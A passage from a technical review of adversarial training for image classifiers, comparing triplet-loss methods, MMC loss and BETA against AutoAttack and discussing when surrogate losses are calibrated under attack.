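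The motivation was that standard adversarial training still left the features of attacked images among those of the wrong class. The cross-entropy term also makes collapse unlikely, because a network that gave every image the same features could not tell the classes apart.

With the same wide network and settings as Mądry and colleagues, TLA scored 86.2% on clean images and 50.0% under PGD with 20 restarts, while standard adversarial training scored 87.1% and 45.2%. Choosing the negatives at random lowered TLA's clean accuracy to 81.0% and its robust accuracy to 45.6%. Using the clean image as the anchor and the attacked one as the positive lowered robustness by about one point.

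The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under the most damaging attack rose only from 17.3% to 17.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 44.8% to 40.9%. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the most damaging attack rose by 0.1 points.

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar method, AT²L. The attacked image is again the anchor, but the positive is the clean version of the same image, and the negative comes from the class that the model mistakes the attacked image for. The triplet loss therefore pulls each attacked image towards its clean version, much as an embedding-distance penalty does, and also pushes it away from that class. The full loss adds cross-entropy on both the clean and the attacked image.

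The evidence for AT²L is weak. Li and colleagues tested it mainly with a one-step attack and with C&W, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The version trained on gradient attacks had almost no robustness to C&W, even though its training included multi-step attacks. Training on C&W examples protected against both.

Li and colleagues also added the triplet term to three existing defences. The term lowered the error under a multi-step attack from 20.9% to 13.4% for a defence that encodes pixel values in a form that blocks gradients. All three defences hide or distort gradients, and Li and colleagues note that targeted attacks had already broken defences of this type. A lower error under the older attacks may mean only that the gradients became less useful to the attacker.

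### Which gains survive a stronger attack?

Croce and Hein retested several of these models, but not AT²L, when they introduced AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show accuracy under each of AutoAttack's two PGD attacks, the second of which targets each of nine wrong classes in turn. Ding and colleagues trained the margin-based model to increase the distance from each image to the decision boundary.

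| Model | Clean | Original test | AutoAttack | Cross-entropy attack | Score-difference attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 |
| TLA | 86.2 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 49.7 | 47.4 |
| MMC, adversarially trained | 80.9 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 57.1 | 43.5 |
| MMC, no adversarial training | 93.5 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 89.5 | 0.0 |
| Margin-based training | 84.4 | 47.2 | 41.4 | 50.1 | 41.7 |

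TLA kept most of its advantage, staying 3.4 points ahead of standard adversarial training with the same architecture. The gap is probably not due to chance, since robust accuracy under PGD moved by only about a point, with no clear trend, when Mao and colleagues varied the number of candidate negatives from 250 to 2,000. But TLA also trains on clean images and takes longer per step, so the triplet loss may not account for all of the gain. Combining early stopping with a larger network helped more, and a model that Rice and colleagues trained this way reached 53.4% under AutoAttack.

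The MMC loss fared much worse. With adversarial training, it originally led cross-entropy by 1.1 points, but its score fell by 11.5 points under AutoAttack. The retest did not include the cross-entropy model from that comparison. If that model had lost about three points, as the standard model did, cross-entropy would have been the more robust choice. The table does not settle this, because the standard model also uses a larger network.

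Such errors are common because an attack that works well against networks trained with cross-entropy can fail against a network trained with another loss, which makes the new loss look better than it is. In the last two columns, the results of the two attacks differ by half a point for the standard model, almost 14 points for the adversarially trained MMC model, and 89 points for the MMC model without adversarial training.

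### When does a lower loss mean fewer errors?

Theorists ask whether minimising a surrogate loss also minimises the error rate. A loss is calibrated if, at each input separately, bringing the expected loss to its minimum also brings the expected error to its minimum. It is consistent if the same holds for averages over the whole data distribution. Without an attacker, the two properties are equivalent, and the usual classification losses have both.

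An attacker changes this. Suppose that an image has the label +1 half the time and −1 half the time. The model outputs a score s, its answer is the sign of s, and its loss for label y is ln(1 + e⁻ʸˢ). No model can have an error below 50% here, with or without an attack. Compare a model whose score is 0.5 everywhere within the budget with one whose score varies between −0.01 and 0.01:

| Scores within the budget | Logistic loss under attack | Ramp loss under attack | Error under attack |
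|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.724 | 0.50 | 50% |
| From −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.698 | 1.00 | 100% |

The second model has the lower logistic loss but twice the error, because the attacker can always find a score with the wrong sign. Narrowing its range of scores further brings the loss towards its minimum of ln 2 (≈ 0.693), while the error stays at 100%. Other convex losses have the same problem, because the average of the losses at s and −s is never below the loss at 0. When the labels are evenly split, a score of zero is therefore optimal, and scores near zero are the easiest to flip. Without an attacker, scores near zero do no harm, since each input has only one score and either sign gives an error of 50%.

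The ramp loss in the table is 1 for a wrong answer, falls linearly as the correct score rises from 0 to 0.5, and is 0 above 0.5. It isn't convex, and it ranks the two models correctly because it penalizes a score near 0 about as much as a wrong answer. But its gradient is zero on every wrong answer, which makes training harder.

According to Robey and colleagues' history of the theory, Bao and colleagues and Meunier and colleagues claimed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack, although some non-convex losses are. Awasthi and colleagues disputed this and extended the calibration results beyond linear models. In 2023, Frank and Niles-Weed proved consistency results for margin-based losses, a family that includes the ramp loss. Where such results hold, minimizing the loss also minimizes the error under attack, but only if the learner solves both halves of the min-max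 problem, which PGD cannot guarantee.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the failure in the example depends on evenly split labels and most CIFAR-10 images have one clear label. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) nevertheless reports that ADV-COMP-SUM, a training method based on its analysis of such losses, outperformed TRADES. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was higher by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 1.1. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the gains were 1.0 and 0.3 points.

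### Different objectives for the attacker and the learner

Robey and colleagues' objection to cross-entropy applies only to the attacker, who maximises it, and not to the learner, who minimises it. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The learner can safely minimise this bound because the error cannot exceed it, but the attacker may raise the bound without raising the error.

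They illustrate this with a linear classifier that has two input features and three classes, with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The clean input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Input | Score of class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (0, −1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Highest cross-entropy: (0, −0.20) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
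| Highest score difference: (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy leaves the answer correct, so the model would appear robust even under an attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly. A perturbation that raises class 3 above class 1 causes an error at a lower cross-entropy.

BETA, an attack that maximizes the score difference, runs separately for every wrong class and keeps the largest result. An adversarial example exists if the true maximum is above zero, but not if it is below zero.

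The next table compares ResNet-18 models at their best checkpoint and at the end of training. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under four multi-step attacks. This is safer than relying on one attack, because attacks meant to be stronger than plain PGD sometimes reduced accuracy less.

| Training attack | Best: clean | Best: robust | Last: clean | Last: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 43.6 | 83.2 | 39.5 |
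| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.3 | 81.4 | 41.0 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.3 | 85.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 45.3 | 81.7 | 45.3 |

BETA's advantage is large at the end of training but small at the best checkpoint, so early stopping provides much of the same benefit. The comparison also favours BETA because, with ten classes, BETA runs nine attacks on each image while PGD runs one. The experiments do not include PGD with nine restarts.

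Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong objective. However, robust overfitting also fell in the experiments with squared error, where the attacker was still maximising a surrogate loss, which suggests that the attacker's objective is not the full explanation.

The argument is better supported for testing. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models then available, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack and was about five times as fast. AutoAttack's own score-difference attack did equally well with the same number of steps, which suggests the objective matters more than the rest of the procedure.
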